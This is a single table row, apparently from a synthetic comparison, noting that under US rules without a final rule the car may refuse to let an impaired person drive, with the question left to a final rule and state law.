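| Refuse to let an impaired person drive (US, no final rule) | The car | The final rule would have to settle this | The final rule and state law would have to settle this |
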